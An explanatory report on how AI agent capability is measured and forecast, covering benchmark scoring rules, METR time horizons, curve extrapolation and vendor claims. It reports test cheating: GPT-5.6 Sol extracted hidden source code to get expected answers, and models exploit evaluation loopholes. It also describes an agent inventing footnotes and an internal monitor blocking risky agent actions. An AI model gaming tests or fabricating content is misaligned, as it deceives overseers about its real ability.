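An agent that plans a whole trip but never buys the ticket has either mostly succeeded or failed, depending on the scoring rule. *RSIAgent* (2026) gives the two usual rules. If sᵢ is the share of credit an agent earns on task i, from 0 to 1, and there are N tasks:

Partial score = 100 × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

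Binary score = 100 × (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1) / N

The choice makes a large difference in the results from *OSWorld 2.0*:

| Model | Binary score | Partial score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $26 |

Opus 4.7 beats GPT-5.5 by five points on the binary score and trails it slightly on the partial score. Neither gap is large for 108 tasks, but a buyer's choice of model would depend on which score they used. The consultant needs the binary score for bookings. The partial score is more relevant to a draft report, which she would edit anyway.

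The binary score also falls steeply as tasks get longer. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 completed 20% to 24% of tasks that take a person under 45 minutes. No model in that comparison completed a task longer than 163 minutes. The models could operate the software, but they forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived midway and guessed when they should have asked. They spent less than 7% of their effort on fixing mistakes.

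Scores also depend on how repeated attempts are counted. Astra's 62.5% on AA-AnalystAgent counts only the questions it answered correctly in all five attempts. It may have answered each of the remaining 37.5% correctly up to four times, so its average success rate on a single attempt could be anything from 62.5% to 92.5%. A company that reported the single-attempt rate could therefore publish a much higher score for the same answers.

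Two scores on the same benchmark may cover different tasks. *RSIAgent* used 82 of the 108 tasks in OSWorld 2.0. On Agents' Last Exam, another test of professional work, OpenAI compared Astra's score on 122 tasks with a competitor's score on 113.

### Technical and organisational difficulty

*Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes technical from organisational difficulty. Technical difficulty is what remains when the agent already has the goal, the information and the authority to act. Getting three suppliers to agree on a date is organisationally difficult because the agent has to get their replies, notice when one contradicts another and know who may approve a change. Once everyone has replied, the task takes no special skill.

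They divide the organisational side into six dimensions: how tasks depend on each other, who holds the information, who has authority, timing, conflicting interests, and conditions that change during the work. They then had a language model read the papers behind 522 prominent benchmarks. Only 118 (23%) were described as including any of the six dimensions in their tasks, environment or scoring, and 16% measured performance on one separately. GDPval was not among the 118. Its tasks come from real professional work, but the agent works alone and receives all the material at the start.

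Contradictory documents were the most common way to make information hard to obtain. Only four benchmarks included knowledge held by a colleague, although much of the consultant's correspondence consists of asking people for things only they know.

The language model could code only what each paper described, so the survey may have missed features that a paper left out. Two of the researchers also work at Mercor, which sells test and training data to AI companies and could profit from demand for new benchmarks. Still, the count supports the modest claim that the best-known tests mostly leave this kind of work out. The gap is narrowing. In the sample, 33% of the 2026 benchmarks were described as having at least one of the dimensions, compared with 1 of the 49 from before 2023.

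### Do high scores mean useful agents?

In February 2026, after models had matched experts on GDPval, an Epoch AI researcher tried to give AI agents three tasks from his own job. One agent built a working web page for an economic model, but many of the numbers were wrong. Another wrote an article that he would rather have rewritten from scratch. A third copied an article into a newsletter site and made up the footnotes. Three tasks chosen by one person prove little about agents in general, and the products are now out of date, but failures of this kind would have taken up the consultant's time.

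METR has run larger experiments with programmers. In early 2025 it recruited 16 experienced open-source developers and decided at random whether they could use AI on each of 246 tasks. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. But the developers thought it had made them 20% faster, as Dubach notes in a review of research on coding tools.

That trial is now history. METR began a second one in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and METR (2026) reports the results:

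| Group | Change in time per task with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten developers who returned | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, and METR considers the estimates unreliable. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Those are probably the tasks where AI helps most, so the true saving is likely to be larger. Consistent with this, TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, found a 6% speedup overall, but 12% on tasks where the developer had expected AI to save substantial time.

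A benchmark tests an agent on its own, while these trials timed people who had to write requests, wait and check the results, so the trials don't show that the benchmarks were wrong by the same amount. The consultant wants to know how many hours an agent would save her, and the trials are closer to measuring that.

Time saved can also be misleading, because AI can change which tasks people choose to do. Someone who builds an elaborate chart in ten minutes instead of a day hasn't gained a day if they would otherwise not have made the chart. For this reason, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers between February and April how much more value they created with AI. Dubach puts the company-wide productivity gain at roughly 10%, based on six research efforts, with AI writing 27% of the code in use.

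### Can a biased benchmark still track change?

Forecasters may not need a benchmark to be realistic. If its scores always overstate an agent's usefulness by the same amount, the error cancels out when a forecaster compares scores from two dates, just as bathroom scales that always read two kilos heavy still show weight loss.

Epoch AI cites METR's finding that time horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than the headline figures, which come mainly from software tasks. Yet both grew at about the same rate, roughly two doublings a year. A factor of 40 to 100 is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, so computer use was about three years behind. Someone who used the headline time horizon to forecast how well agents could book trains would have greatly overestimated their ability but got the rate of improvement about right. But this compares one set of tests with another, so it doesn't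 show that progress on either matched progress on real work.

The bias in SWE-bench Verified scores has changed over time. If a model solves half of the 418 tasks without known faults and none of the 82 faulty ones, it scores 42%, and faulty tasks make up 28% of its failures. A later model that solves 95% of the 418 and still none of the faulty ones scores 79%. Faulty tasks then make up 80% of its failures, so further improvement can barely raise its score. Leaked answers raise scores, and probably did so more for newer models whose training data included more of the solutions. Bengio and colleagues also report that it has become more common for models to exploit loopholes in evaluations.

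The developer trials offer a rough check of benchmark scores against real work. The returning developers went from losing time with AI to apparently saving it, as we would expect from rising scores, but the intervals are too wide to show whether usefulness rose in proportion to the scores. There isn't even a rough check for organisational work, because so few prominent benchmarks measure it.

The consultant can therefore put some trust in a rise on a fairly new benchmark, provided that the tasks, scaffold and scoring rule stay the same and the scores are still well below the ceiling. She should put much less trust in the last few points gained on an old one. She can also test the bias herself by giving each new agent the same 20 past jobs from her diary and comparing her results with the published scores. But if an agent completes 10 of the 20, the 95% interval for its true success rate runs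 from 27% to 73%, so a rise to 14 with the next model could easily be luck.

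## How is a trend in agent performance extended into the future?

The consultant's contract would run to the end of 2028, and nobody can yet test an agent from 2028. Forecasters instead fit a curve to past results and extend it to the date they care about. The forecast depends on what they plot, which models they include and how far beyond the data they extend the curve.

### Scores plotted against release dates

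The simplest method plots benchmark scores against the dates on which models came out. A straight line soon fails, because it ends up above 100%. Forecasters usually fit a sigmoid instead, an S-shaped curve that starts near zero, rises fastest in the middle and flattens near the top. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) use this form:

score = σ(a × date + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

In the sigmoid, a sets how fast scores rise and b sets when they rise. Suppose the best agent on a test of website tasks scores 20% one year and 40% the next (invented figures). Undoing the sigmoid turns each score into ln(score / (1 − score)), which goes from −1.39 to −0.41, a rise of 0.98. If this value keeps rising by 0.98 a year, the next three scores are 64%, 83% and 93%. A straight line through the two original scores gives 60%, 80% and 100%, and then an impossible 120%.

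Pimpale and colleagues fit this curve only to frontier models, those whose scores no earlier model had beaten. This suits forecasts of the best agents' performance but leaves few data points to fit.

### Going through a general ability score

Their second method puts a latent ability score between the date and the benchmark. This is one number per model, inferred from many results and used to predict others. A straight line predicts the ability score from the date, and a sigmoid then predicts the benchmark score from the ability score:

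ability = c × date + d

score = σ(e × ability + f)

They tried two ability scores. One was the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two models' answers. The other was the first principal component of a table of benchmark scores, which is the weighted combination of those scores that captures the most variation between models.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives σ(ec × date + ed + f), which is also a sigmoid of the date, so the extra step doesn't allow any new shape of curve. It can still help because the line is fitted to frontier models, while the sigmoid is fitted to every model with both scores, including weaker ones.

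Pimpale and colleagues compared the methods in a backtest, fitting each method to earlier models and checking its predictions against the performance of later models. They sorted 38 models by release date into four groups, fitted on the first group and predicted the second, then fitted on the first two and predicted the third, and so on. They also tried using training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, in place of the date. The table gives the root-mean-square error, a measure of typical error, for frontier models. An error of 0.1 means ten percentage points.

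| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from date | Starting from compute |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.125 | 0.119 |
| Through Elo | 0.095 | 0.197 |
| Through the principal component | 0.082 | 0.105 |

Release date gave more accurate forecasts than compute on both two-step routes. The date doesn't itself affect a model, but it probably stands in for the combination of better algorithms and bigger training runs. Pimpale and colleagues continued with Elo, even though the principal component had the smaller error, because nearly every leading model has an Elo rating.

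These errors are a weak guide to a two-year forecast. Some of the test periods lasted only two months, and the six benchmarks consisted of questions and short instructions rather than agent tasks.

### How the January 2026 forecasts turned out

Pimpale and colleagues then forecast performance on agent benchmarks. They made one forecast for their own scaffold and another for the best published results, because a model's score depends on its scaffold. They ran 17 models in their own scaffold, a simple one with a command line, a Python shell and a file editor. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified, the set of software bugs described earlier, in that scaffold and 62% in the best public one.

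| Forecast for January 2026 | Simple scaffold | Best published results |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 55% | 66% |

The choice of scaffold shifted the forecast by almost two years. Agents were expected to reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026 with the best scaffolds, but not until January 2028 with the simple one.

In February 2026, OpenAI put the best score on SWE-bench Verified at 80.9%. The forecast of 87% was about six points too high, an error well within the range seen in the backtest. Faulty tasks limit scores on this benchmark to about 84%, which may explain some of the error, since the fitted curve could rise to 100%.

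The 54% forecast is harder to judge because it applies to one scaffold. Newer models reached 73.2% in another unchanged scaffold, which suggests that 54% was too low. For Cybench, a high score in January 2026 would count against the 55% forecast only if it came from an equally simple scaffold, and against either Cybench forecast only if the testers allowed the same number of attempts.

### METR's time horizon

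METR's time horizon can put models released years apart on one scale because it is based on task length, which has no upper limit, while a benchmark score cannot go above 100%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes how METR measures the time horizon.

They began by timing skilled people on most of 170 tasks, which took from a second to 30 hours, and estimated the times for the rest. Agents then attempted each task about eight times. For each agent, they fitted a curve that relates its success to the length of the task:

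chance of success = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the success rate is σ(0), or one half. An agent with a horizon of two hours and a β of 0.8 would complete about 75% of half-hour tasks and 25% of eight-hour tasks.

The last step is a straight line through the logarithm of the horizon against release date. If D is the doubling time in days, the line is:

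log₂ h = constant + date / D

The horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, with an estimated doubling time of 207 days (95% interval 166 to 240).

Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of this line more than any single point on it. If their tasks happen to be easy for AI, every model's horizon will be too long by a similar factor, which raises the whole line but leaves its slope about the same.

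A horizon measures tasks by how long they would take a capable newcomer. When METR tested agents on fixes to its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the software's maintainers, and the agents' results matched the contractors' times. The consultant knows her own files, so if the same ratio held in her office, a job that takes her 20 minutes might take a newcomer between 100 minutes and six hours.

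The choice of tasks is a bigger worry. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people on contrived tasks. METR concedes much of the criticism of the tasks, acknowledging that all of them can be scored by a computer, none involve dealing with other agents, and few penalize mistakes. Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extends the method to fields such as self-driving, with weaker data. It reports similar rates of improvement at very different levels, as in the computer-use results described earlier.

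### From a doubling time to a date

If a horizon starts at h₀ and doubles every D days, then after n days it is h₀ × 2^(n/D). Setting this equal to a target and solving for n gives:

days needed = D × log₂(target / h₀)

*The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026), a study of whether companies will build their own software, gives the latest figures in METR's series. The leading model, released in April 2026, had a horizon of 17.4 hours at 50% success and 3.1 hours at 80%. Growing from 3.1 hours to an eight-hour working day takes log₂(8 / 3.1), or 1.37, doublings. At one doubling every four months (122 days), this takes about 167 days, so an agent should have reached eight hours at 80% between mid-September and mid-October 2026.

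Extending the trend from the newest record holder probably makes the forecast date too early, because a record is often partly luck. Malo and colleagues instead extended a line fitted to all the leading models since 2023, leaving out any with a 50% horizon above 16 hours. At 80% success, their line reaches a working month (167 hours) in September 2028 and a working year (2,000 hours) in January 2030. Those dates imply a doubling time of about 136 days. Traced backwards at that rate, the line crosses eight hours around the end of January 2027.

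METR's older series does not show which date is closer, because it ends with models released in April 2026 and, as Malo and colleagues note, METR no longer actively updates it. METR's newest results, published on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), come from a changed set of tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report in MIT Technology Review, describes the added tasks as far longer and more open-ended. The consultant should treat the eight-hour crossing as plausible but unconfirmed until she has an 80% figure for a newer model, and should check which set of tasks that figure comes from.

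The same update gives her a reason to keep her categories separate. Progress stayed exponential on some tasks, but models were weaker on tasks that required judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful.

### What a higher success rate costs

The consultant needs her accounts to be right in 95% of months, and METR publishes horizons only for 50% and 80%. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to convert between success rates. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human working time. Its chance of getting through a task of length t is then:

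chance of success = 0.5^(t/h)

For 80% success, t must be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 times h, so the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% one.

The measured ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is usually lower than Ord's rule predicts. METR first estimated a 50% horizon of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. Ord's rule predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a LessWrong comment thread, relays METR's figures for GPT-5 of 137 and 25 minutes, a ratio of 0.18. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

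Tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty, which is one reason an agent's 80% horizon (the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time) is shorter than a constant risk of failure per minute would predict. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A constant risk per minute leaves out this variation. GPT-5 can't do even some fairly short tasks, and these failures lower its 80% horizon.

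METR's own curve allows for this through β. Solving it for a success rate p gives:

horizon at p = h × ((1 − p) / p)^(1/β)

The April 2026 model's horizons of 17.4 and 3.1 hours imply a β of about 0.80. The table extends both rules to higher success rates.

| Success rate | Constant chance of failure | METR's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17.4 hours | 17.4 hours |
| 80% | 5.6 hours | 3.1 hours |
| 95% | 77 minutes | 27 minutes |
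| 99% | 15 minutes | 3 minutes |

The last two rows are calculated rather than measured. METR explains that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could spoil the result.

The 50% and 80% horizons have doubled at nearly the same rate, so requiring a higher success rate delays the date when agents can complete tasks of a given length by a roughly fixed amount. On METR's curve, this model's 80% horizon is 2.5 doublings behind its 50% horizon, or about ten months at 122 days per doubling. Its 95% horizon is about 21 months behind the 50% horizon.

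Suppose the monthly accounts take three hours (an invented figure). The trend reaches three hours in September 2026 if extended from 77 minutes, and in March 2027 if extended from 27 minutes. Both dates are more optimistic than the consultant's forecast, which gave a 40% chance by the end of 2027. But both are for software tasks, measured by the hours a newcomer would need. If a newcomer would need twelve hours for her accounts, each date is two doublings, or eight months, later.

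Her accounts could also be easier than their length suggests. METR does not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because each can be done separately, and much of her bookkeeping is similarly matching receipts one at a time. She would learn more by running an agent on a few past months than by refining the conversion, since an agent that can do one month's accounts can probably do most of the others.

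### Horizons beyond the longest tasks

To find where an agent's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks that the agent often fails, and it has few left. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in its suite take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, which includes the 17.4 hours used earlier.

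The human completion times are also less reliable for long tasks. When METR (2026) introduced the 228-task suite in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest.

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader from only two months earlier (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The 95% interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, so the jump could have been real progress or noise.

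Cheating can widen the range further. METR (2026) counts a run as cheating when the model exploits a bug in the test or breaks the rules of the task. It detected this more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's horizon ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated such runs. If the horizon doubles every 122 days, that gap equals about a year and a half of progress.

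By September, METR was testing Claude Opus 5.5 on five difficult tasks, including a restricted version of a contest to speed up the training of a small language model (METR, 2026). Such tasks can show whether a model could help with AI research, but five are too few to fit a curve of success rate against task length.

### Many benchmarks on one scale

When one test runs out of hard tasks, forecasters can connect it to others. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a study by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, place models and benchmarks on a single scale:

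score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's latent ability score, D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and α sets how sharply scores rise as ability passes difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The method relies on models taking overlapping sets of benchmarks, so it can compare two models that never took the same benchmark if other models link the benchmarks they did take. Ho and colleagues fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They fixed the difficulty of one old benchmark at zero and its α at one, since otherwise they could have shifted or stretched the whole scale without changing any prediction.

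Suppose, as an invented example, that two models have abilities of 2.65 and 3.20, and that two benchmarks both have an α of 3. On the easier benchmark, with a difficulty of 1.5, the models score 97% and 99%, so progress seems to have stopped. On the harder one, with a difficulty of 3, they score 26% and 65%. The gain on the ability scale is 0.55 in both cases, and the scale keeps showing gains as long as some benchmarks in the collection remain hard enough.

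A gain of 0.55 is also what Ho and colleagues found the best models making each year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). To give the number a meaning, they related ability to METR's 50% horizon, in minutes:

time horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

For GPT-5, which has an ability score of 2.65, this gives a time horizon of 181 minutes, compared with the 137 minutes METR first measured. If ability rises by 0.55 a year, the horizon doubles about every four months. Ability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks with enough data.

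Ho and colleagues think the scale overstates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, where most models still score near zero. Because the scale gives each model a single number, it also can't show that a model is better at some kinds of task than others. Claude models, for example, did better than that number predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on a test that uses images.

### Has the trend changed?

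METR's published doubling times depend on the trend line's start date and on which tasks are in the test suite. The older suite had 170 tasks and the newer one has 228.

| Models included | Older suite | Newer suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (older estimates for the earliest models) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Both columns suggest that progress has sped up. In the rows from 2023 and 2024, the doubling time is about a fifth shorter with the new tasks. The new suite lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which steepened the trend line. METR had run only 14 models on the new suite, so a few such changes can move the slope noticeably. In March, METR also corrected a fitting mistake that had affected its measurements. Using the later data, Malo and colleagues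 estimate a doubling time of 129 days for models since 2023 (95% interval 102 to 154).

The speed-up appears in other data too. Ho and colleagues fitted a trend with a bend to their ability scores, and the best fit placed the bend in April 2024, with scores rising by 0.35 a year before it and 0.69 a year after. The bend is only suggestive evidence, because the same procedure wrongly detected a speed-up in artificial data 38% of the time on average. But it has a plausible cause, since the first reasoning models appeared shortly afterwards.

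If that is the cause, the faster pace may not last. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January figures, estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and forecasts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027. Reasoning models rely heavily on reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. Companies could increase spending on it very quickly while it used a small share of their computing power, but can't keep doing so once that share is large.

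Evidence from November 2026 suggests the opposite. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that the ability scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with the research. The conclusion depends heavily on which models are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that the public models alone could be consistent with a single jump in early 2026 and an otherwise unchanged pace, but he thinks that adding Anthropic's unreleased models rules this out. The trend in public models is the relevant one for the consultant, and the internal models are an early sign of what may go on sale.

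Test results can rise faster without useful work also rising faster. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolated horizons greatly overstate what agents do inside AI companies. He reports that OpenAI's own 80% horizon on real work grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict if extended.

### Curves that bend

All these lines assume a constant doubling time. METR prefers an exponential because it fitted the data from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that rises towards infinity at a fixed date. METR also rejects an S-curve for now because growth hasn't visibly slowed. The early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, so small differences in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling.

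A good fit so far does not rule out a bend later. Suppose the 80% horizon was 3.1 hours in mid-April 2026 and the next doubling takes 122 days. After that, each doubling might take 10% longer than the one before, the same time, or 10% less. Two doublings would take 256, 244 or 232 days, differences too small to detect in measurements this noisy. By the end of 2028 the three curves are far apart:

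| Each doubling takes | 80% horizon at the end of 2028 (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| 10% longer than the last | 234 hours, or about six working weeks |
| The same time | 860 hours, or about five working months |
| 10% less than the last | 187,000 hours, or more than 90 working years |

The last figure is more a reason to doubt the formula than a forecast, since nobody could test an agent on a task that long. For the consultant, whose jobs take hours, the three curves give similar dates. But someone forecasting when agents could run a year-long research project would have to choose among the curves with almost no evidence.

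Backtests show that such extrapolations have recently underestimated progress. Malo and colleagues fitted a line to the horizons of leading models released in 2023 and 2024. The eight leading models that followed were all above the line, and their median horizon was 3.6 times the prediction. At the more recent doubling time of 129 days, that gap equals about eight months of progress. Ho and colleagues ran a similar check on their ability scores, using data up to September 2024, just before the first reasoning models. The trend slightly underestimated the following year's scores.

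The eight misses are not independent. The models shared the same tasks and many of the same advances in training, so one change in the pace of progress could have put them all above the line. Malo and colleagues also warn that the choice of models and changes in the mix of tasks may have affected the result. Their ranges for future dates are probably too narrow, because they allow for a different selection of models but not of tasks.

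## How much can vendor reports be trusted?

Forecasters often have to take the newest point on a trend line from the company that sells the model. OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 included dozens of scores, praise from customers and a promise of access within days. These are all vendor reports, but they support different conclusions.

### What each kind of report can prove

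| Kind of report | What it can establish | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| System card, a technical document on a model's tests and risks | One model got a result under the stated conditions | The description may be too thin for anyone to repeat the test |
| Launch table | The model can reach these scores in some settings | Settings may differ between rows and between competitors |
| Internal productivity figure | The company's own staff use the model heavily | The company defines the measure and often does the grading |
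| Usage data | What customers ask for, and roughly how it goes | Customers choose tasks they expect to work |
| Roadmap | What the company intends or hopes | Nothing has happened yet |
| Customer story | At least one buyer found a use for the product | The company picks the buyer |

System cards are usually the most useful vendor reports, though they vary a lot. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, thezvi contrasts Google's brief overview of its Gemini 3 Pro tests with the 150 pages Anthropic published on Claude Opus 4.5. Even Anthropic's card mentioned several tests without giving the results.

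Usage data cover far more tasks than any benchmark, but someone has to judge which tasks succeeded. Anthropic (2026) measures success by asking Claude about anonymised conversations, so Claude grades its own work. It finds that success falls as the time a person would need rises, which agrees with METR's tests. The successes are also partly due to the users. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 coding sessions, users made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it.

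Customer stories are the weakest of the six as evidence of capability. Anthropic and a partner surveyed over 500 technical leaders for *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report* and concluded that organisations use agents for work well beyond single steps. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams that build agents and surveyed the builders of 86 systems in production or pilot use. In 68% of the systems, the agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 74% depend mainly on people to evaluate the results. The two findings are compatible, since ten steps is well beyond one, but only the second would help the consultant judge how closely she'd have to watch an agent. The second study dates from 2025, and its respondents probably came disproportionately from the researchers' own networks.

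Market forecasts by analyst firms are a separate and weaker kind of evidence. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a prediction by the firm Gartner that the share of employees who acquire, modify or create technology out of their IT department's sight would grow from 41% in 2022 to 75% by 2027. The figures come from a press report, so the paper's readers get the prediction third-hand and without its method. The prediction is also about what employees will do, not what agents will be able to do. The consultant can leave it out of her capability forecast.

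### What only vendors can see

Vendors can observe unreleased models, internal use, and failures in deployment that are too rare for an outside test to catch. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports Anthropic's figures for August 2026, when about 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time. An automatic monitor checked more than a billion of their decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. Over 21,000 actions were blocked that month, yet an outside test with 1,000 actions would probably have found none. The figure covers only actions the monitor classified as dangerous, so it leaves out errors such as putting a receipt in the wrong tax category.

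In *When AI Builds AI*, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says public evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases". Sarma and colleagues think the laboratories are best placed to track this automation but want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations they forecast. A forecaster can act on both views by using a vendor's measurements and ignoring its predictions.

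Even a fully disclosed result can mislead if people quote only the headline figure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a test of research judgement. The company took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off in an unhelpful direction and asked models what they would do next. The judge, another Claude model that could see how each session ended, preferred Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. According to a footnote, for 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

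### Two scores for Astra on one day

Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard scaffold and 99.9% in the scaffold with OpenAI's own features, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter. Each score was the best of six results at different levels of reasoning effort. ARC Prize published all twelve results on launch day.

| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
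| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI's launch table listed Astra at 99.9% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 30.2% in the same row. A footnote disclosed that Astra had used OpenAI's own scaffold. Opus 5's score came from the standard scaffold, with which Astra leads by 32 points instead of 70. TNW reports that the chip maker Nvidia later built a scaffold with which Opus 5 cleared every level.

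Both of Astra's scores are real, and ARC Prize now publishes results from both scaffolds. The standard scaffold is better for comparing models. The Provider Adapter is closer to what a developer could build, because it uses documented features that any customer can call.

A reported score also depends on which run the vendor chooses. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found that a draft sent to journalists gave Astra's score as 98.6% rather than the published 99.9%. ARC Prize measured 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort, and OpenAI's table reports the best score at any effort, so the change probably came from choosing a different run. The difference hardly matters at this level, but choosing the best run would matter on a noisier test. If six runs have the same true score and each has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points,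 the best of the six will on average be almost 4 points too high.

Forlini also compared archived copies of the announcement and found that Astra's rate of hallucination, or making things up, on an internal test had gone from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. OpenAI told her that most evaluations vary by a few points and that it had made fixes to give its best estimates. Some of the changes helped competitors. But two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, noted that Astra's system card didn't say how many items the hallucination test had. Without that number, nobody can tell whether the changes are meaningful. A rate of 4% has a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 10% if the test had 100 items, and 3% to 5% if it had 1,000.

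A vendor may have an interest in a test that readers don't know about. When OpenAI presented its model o3 in December 2024, it reported a score of about 25% on FrontierMath, a set of unpublished maths problems on which earlier models had scored under 2%. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark's development, and that this funding became public only on the day of the presentation. The funding is a good reason to want someone else to repeat the test, though it doesn't make the score wrong.

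### AI-written code and the speed of research

Anthropic has published several measures of how much of the company's work AI does. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was a fourfold increase in output, but the company expects the true figure was lower.

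In September, Anthropic added an index of research automation. Claude "leads" 26% of AI research and development by this measure, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means AL4 on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic found no work at AL5. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company compiled about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then studied how staff did the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the AL levels.

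A jump from 1% to 26% in six months can exaggerate the change in ability. If a lot of work was just below AL4 in February, a modest improvement could have moved much of it up to AL4. Claude's role as judge is also a concern. Epoch AI, which developed the scale, has published its own 0-to-5 ratings for more than sixty research tasks. Outsiders can compare these with the vendor's ratings, though Epoch's are judgements, not measurements inside a laboratory.

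These figures seem hard to reconcile with the system card for Claude Opus 5, published in July, in which Anthropic reported that the model was "not close to substituting for" the company's research scientists and engineers. It also found that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration caused by AI, roughly a sustained doubling of the speed of research.

Both can be true, because writing code is only part of research. Under a 2025 post by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, one reader argued that if AI really wrote 90% of committed code, a speed-up of less than fourfold would be surprising. The usual formula for partial automation gives a smaller number. If AI makes a share s of the work k times faster and leaves the rest unchanged:

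speed-up = 1 / (1 − s + s/k)

As a made-up example, suppose coding takes 40% of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times faster. The researcher's work as a whole then speeds up by a factor of 1 / (0.6 + 0.04), or about 1.6, and even instant coding would raise that only to about 1.7. Anthropic reports that human review of code has already become a bottleneck.

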